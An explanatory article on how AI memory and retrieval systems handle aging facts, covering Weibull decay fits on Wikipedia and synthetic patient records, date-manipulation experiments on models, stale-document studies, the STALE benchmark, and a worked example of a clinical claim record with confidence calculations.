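The data came from 107 Wikipedia articles and about 400,000 records of 1,163 patients. A program extracted 11,157 facts from the articles and followed them through earlier revisions. Two groups of these facts, including article categories and identifiers, were never replaced, so they had no curve to fit. The other six groups had shapes between 0.17 and 0.35, and nine of the ten groups of patient records had shapes between 0.26 and 0.64. Older facts were therefore replaced less often in all fifteen of these groups. The tenth patient group, chemotherapy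 drugs, had only 64 records and a shape of 1.48. Karhade attributes this high value to the fixed length of a course of treatment.

### Rewording, simulation and pooling

The Wikipedia result measures how often text is edited, which doesn't tell us how often it is wrong. Opening sentences changed most often, with a median life of about six weeks, but editors can rewrite a sentence many times without changing what it asserts. Karhade suggests that volatile text which survives many edits has been repeatedly validated by editors. It could equally have survived because nobody looked at it closely, as happened with the hoaxes.

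Synthea, a program that generates artificial medical records, produced the patient data, so the curves partly describe the rules its programmers wrote. Karhade acknowledges that real records would be a better test.

Another reason for doubt is statistical. Ord showed that mixing things with different constant hazard rates can produce a Lindy effect even though no single thing gets sturdier. Karhade's own artificial data contain a clear case. One group of facts, which stood for things like jobs and treatments, had a true shape of 1.2, meaning that each fact became more likely to be replaced as it aged. Fitting the group's three settings separately gave shapes of 1.24, 1.22 and 1.15, but pooling them gave 0.90, which would mean that the facts became less likely to be replaced as they aged.

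The Wikipedia groups pool facts from articles as different as "Speed of light" and "Bitcoin", so their low shape values could arise in the same way. Karhade addresses a different worry, that the pattern comes from choosing a Weibull curve. Another standard curve, the log-normal, fitted the data better, and its hazard also falls over most of the range. But a log-normal hazard always falls eventually, so choosing that curve partly builds in the result.

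A pattern that comes from pooling data across settings can still be useful for prediction, as long as the system has no information about the setting. Once the system has that information, for example that a reading comes from intensive care, the advantage of older beliefs can shrink or reverse.

### Whether learned decay improves search

Karhade tested the curves on 200 searches of the artificial data. Each search was about one subject at a random date, and the right results were the records still current then. The measure, NDCG@5, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the right records are near the top of the first five results.

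| Method | NDCG@5 | Share of the first five results that were right |
|---|---|---|
| No time weighting | 0.274 | 25.3% |
| The same decay for every fact | 0.015 | 1.4% |
| Learned decay for each kind of fact, setting and individual | 0.260 | 26.3% |

Uniform decay performed very badly here, and learning the decay rates fixed the problem. But learned decay did no better than ignoring time on the main measure, and it gained only one percentage point in the last column. Methods without time weighting also ranked the first correct record higher on average. The test used artificial facts with lifetimes chosen to follow Weibull curves, which should have favoured Karhade's method, so developers have little reason yet to expect it to help in a real search tool.

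*Caching for the Future* (2026) models an AI's memory on scrub jays, birds that hide food and remember how quickly each kind spoils. In its tests too, a system with one decay rate for everything did worse than one with no model of time, transferring less well to new cases. The most accurate of the systems that searched a memory used a language model to reason about the dates for each question. It scored 67.2%, against 37.5% for the system with a single rate, but it needed an extra call to a language model every time.

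### Changing only the date

Even if a memory store has no decay formula, the model that reads it may respond to the dates it sees. Experimenters can isolate this effect by changing only a document's date. Fang and colleagues found that models moved passages with newer dates up a ranking. They dated the passage in 100th place 2025 and made each passage above it one year older, up to the top passage, dated 1926. After the models ranked the passages again, the top ten were between 0.8 and 4.8 years newer on average. Sorting entirely by date would have made them 90 years newer.

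Part of that small shift may come from random reshuffling rather than a preference for new text, because the oldest dates were all at the top and any reshuffling would have made the top ten newer. The second experiment has the same problem. Four models chose between two equally relevant passages, and Fang and colleagues then dated the preferred passage 1980 and the other 2025. The models switched in 9% to 25% of cases, but there was no matching test in which the preferred passage got the newer date, so we can't tell how many would have switched after any change to the text.

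Oh and colleagues used a better design, because they swapped the same two dates between two versions of a page. The large losses they found in open models came from matching the date in the question, not from favouring newer dates. If a question asked about 10 January, the models tended to trust whichever version had that collection date, even if it was outdated, and whether the other version was dated a day later or a day earlier.

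Telling the models to ignore the collection dates hardly helped. With invented facts, which the models couldn't have learned in training, accuracy fell by more than 90 percentage points. Letting one model reason before answering reduced its drop in accuracy from 30 points to 11. The problem may disappear as models improve, since the two that showed only small effects were GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. For now, the simplest remedy is to leave out dates that are irrelevant to the question.

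Leaving out every date would go too far, because a model needs some way to tell whether old evidence still applies. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform rules where official guidance had changed. When models had answered correctly without help, one outdated document made Llama switch to a wrong answer in 30% of cases and Qwen in 37%, even though neither was told to trust the document. In a separate stress test, GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers.

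For 50 of the cases, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document the same and changed only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering. The guidance was still in force on one date and had been replaced by the other. The models' answers changed little. When the researchers also stated when the guidance had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model changed its answer correctly in all 50 cases and the larger Llama model did so in at least 47.

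The first result is partly excusable. A guideline from 2015 isn't necessarily wrong in 2026, and a model with no information about its replacement can't infer from the two dates that one exists. The models lacked an end date, and they used it well when they had one.

### Memories that have gone stale

Someone has to notice that a memory is out of date before adding an end date to it, and users rarely announce such changes. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an assistant that they cycle to work every day, and months later mentions a broken leg. The user never withdraws the first statement, but an assistant that then plans a week of cycling has failed to notice that the injury makes it out of date.

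The STALE test has 400 such conflicts hidden in long conversation histories, with three questions about each. One asks directly whether the old fact still holds, another is worded as if it does, and the last makes an everyday request that depends on the new situation. The best existing model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2% overall. When a later remark concerned the same matter as the old fact, the model detected the change in 92% of cases if asked directly, but in only 30% if the question was worded as if nothing had changed.

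Most systems with a separate memory store scored below 10%. The best of them, LightMem, usually found the new information, but the old entry was still beside it. When new information arrived during the conversation, LightMem often looked up the old entry but classified only 3.3% of these entries as needing an update.

Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMem, that makes this judgement as soon as new information arrives. It keeps each affected memory, replaces it, marks it as stale or marks the matter as unknown. It also searches for memories about related matters, so news of an injury leads it to review travel plans. GPT-4o mini scored 8.7% alone and 68.0% with CUPMem. The combination still handled fewer than half of the everyday requests correctly.

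Some of the "right" answers in STALE are debatable. In one case, a user who lives in Portland finds a bark scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat, and the expected answer is that the user has moved away. But the user might be on holiday, and asking would be more sensible than silently rewriting the memory. A low score therefore doesn't always mean bad judgement.

*PACMI* (2026) tests longer chains, in which a second memory depends on the first and a third depends on the second. Each of its 100 cases also contains a related memory that is still valid, so a system can't do well just by deleting every memory related to the change.

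Explicit changes are much easier to handle. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) found that ordinary search returns both the old and the new value without identifying which is current. A fixed rule that retires the old value when a new one arrives cut such errors to nearly zero. *Temporal Validity on Real Software Histories* applied the rule to software repairs, which change some fact about the program.

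A rule that always favors the latest statement suits facts that change, such as a program's current settings. For a fixed fact it would be a mistake, because the AI would accept the latest statement however weak its evidence.

### A record for one claim

These findings suggest what a memory should store about a claim. Take an invented record in a clinic's AI system.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Patient A takes drug D |
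| Date stated | 500 days ago |
| Last confirmed | 100 days ago |
| Tests passed | One, a blood test for the drug on the date of last confirmation |
| Kind of fact | Changing, with a scale of 100 days and a shape of 0.5 |

The chance that the claim is true today is roughly

chance it was true when last confirmed × chance it has not changed since

This ignores the small chance that the patient stopped the drug and started again. Suppose the odds were even just before the blood test, and that the test is positive for 95% of patients who take the drug and 20% of those who don't. A positive result makes the first chance 83%. If the claim was true, it had lasted 400 days by then, so the second chance is the 79% from the Weibull example. Multiplying the two gives 65%.

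The next table changes one entry at a time and leaves the rest of the calculation as it was.

| Change to the record | Confidence today |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Date stated: 100 days ago, on the day of the blood test | 30% |
| Last confirmed: today, by the blood test | 83% |
| Last confirmed: 500 days ago, by a blood test on the day of the statement | 9% |
| Tests passed: none, because the later entry only copied the first | 39% |
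| Tests passed: two independent ones, both 100 days ago | 76% |
| Kind of fact: changing, with a constant hazard rate | 30% |
| Kind of fact: fixed, such as a blood group, with an equally good test | 83% |

An earlier date of statement supports this claim only because the shape is below 1. Pooling can make the shape look lower than it is, so a cautious system would use a shape of 1, and therefore ignore the date of statement, unless it had good data on similar patients. The date of last confirmation matters whether the shape is 1 or lower.

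For a fixed claim, such as whether beta-blockers prevent deaths after a heart attack, the second probability is always 100%, so confidence in the claim depends almost entirely on the tests. The record therefore needs a field for the conditions of each test. Without it, a system could count trials run before hospitals routinely reopened arteries as tests of the drugs in today's patients.

A changing claim also needs an end date, for the reason Ahmed's experiment revealed. If a doctor stops drug D on 3 March, the system should add that date and keep the record. Its confidence that the patient takes the drug today drops to almost zero, but it can still answer correctly when someone asks what the patient was taking in February. It should also list the other entries that depend on the claim, such as a warning not to prescribe a second drug that reacts badly with D, so it can review them the same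 day.
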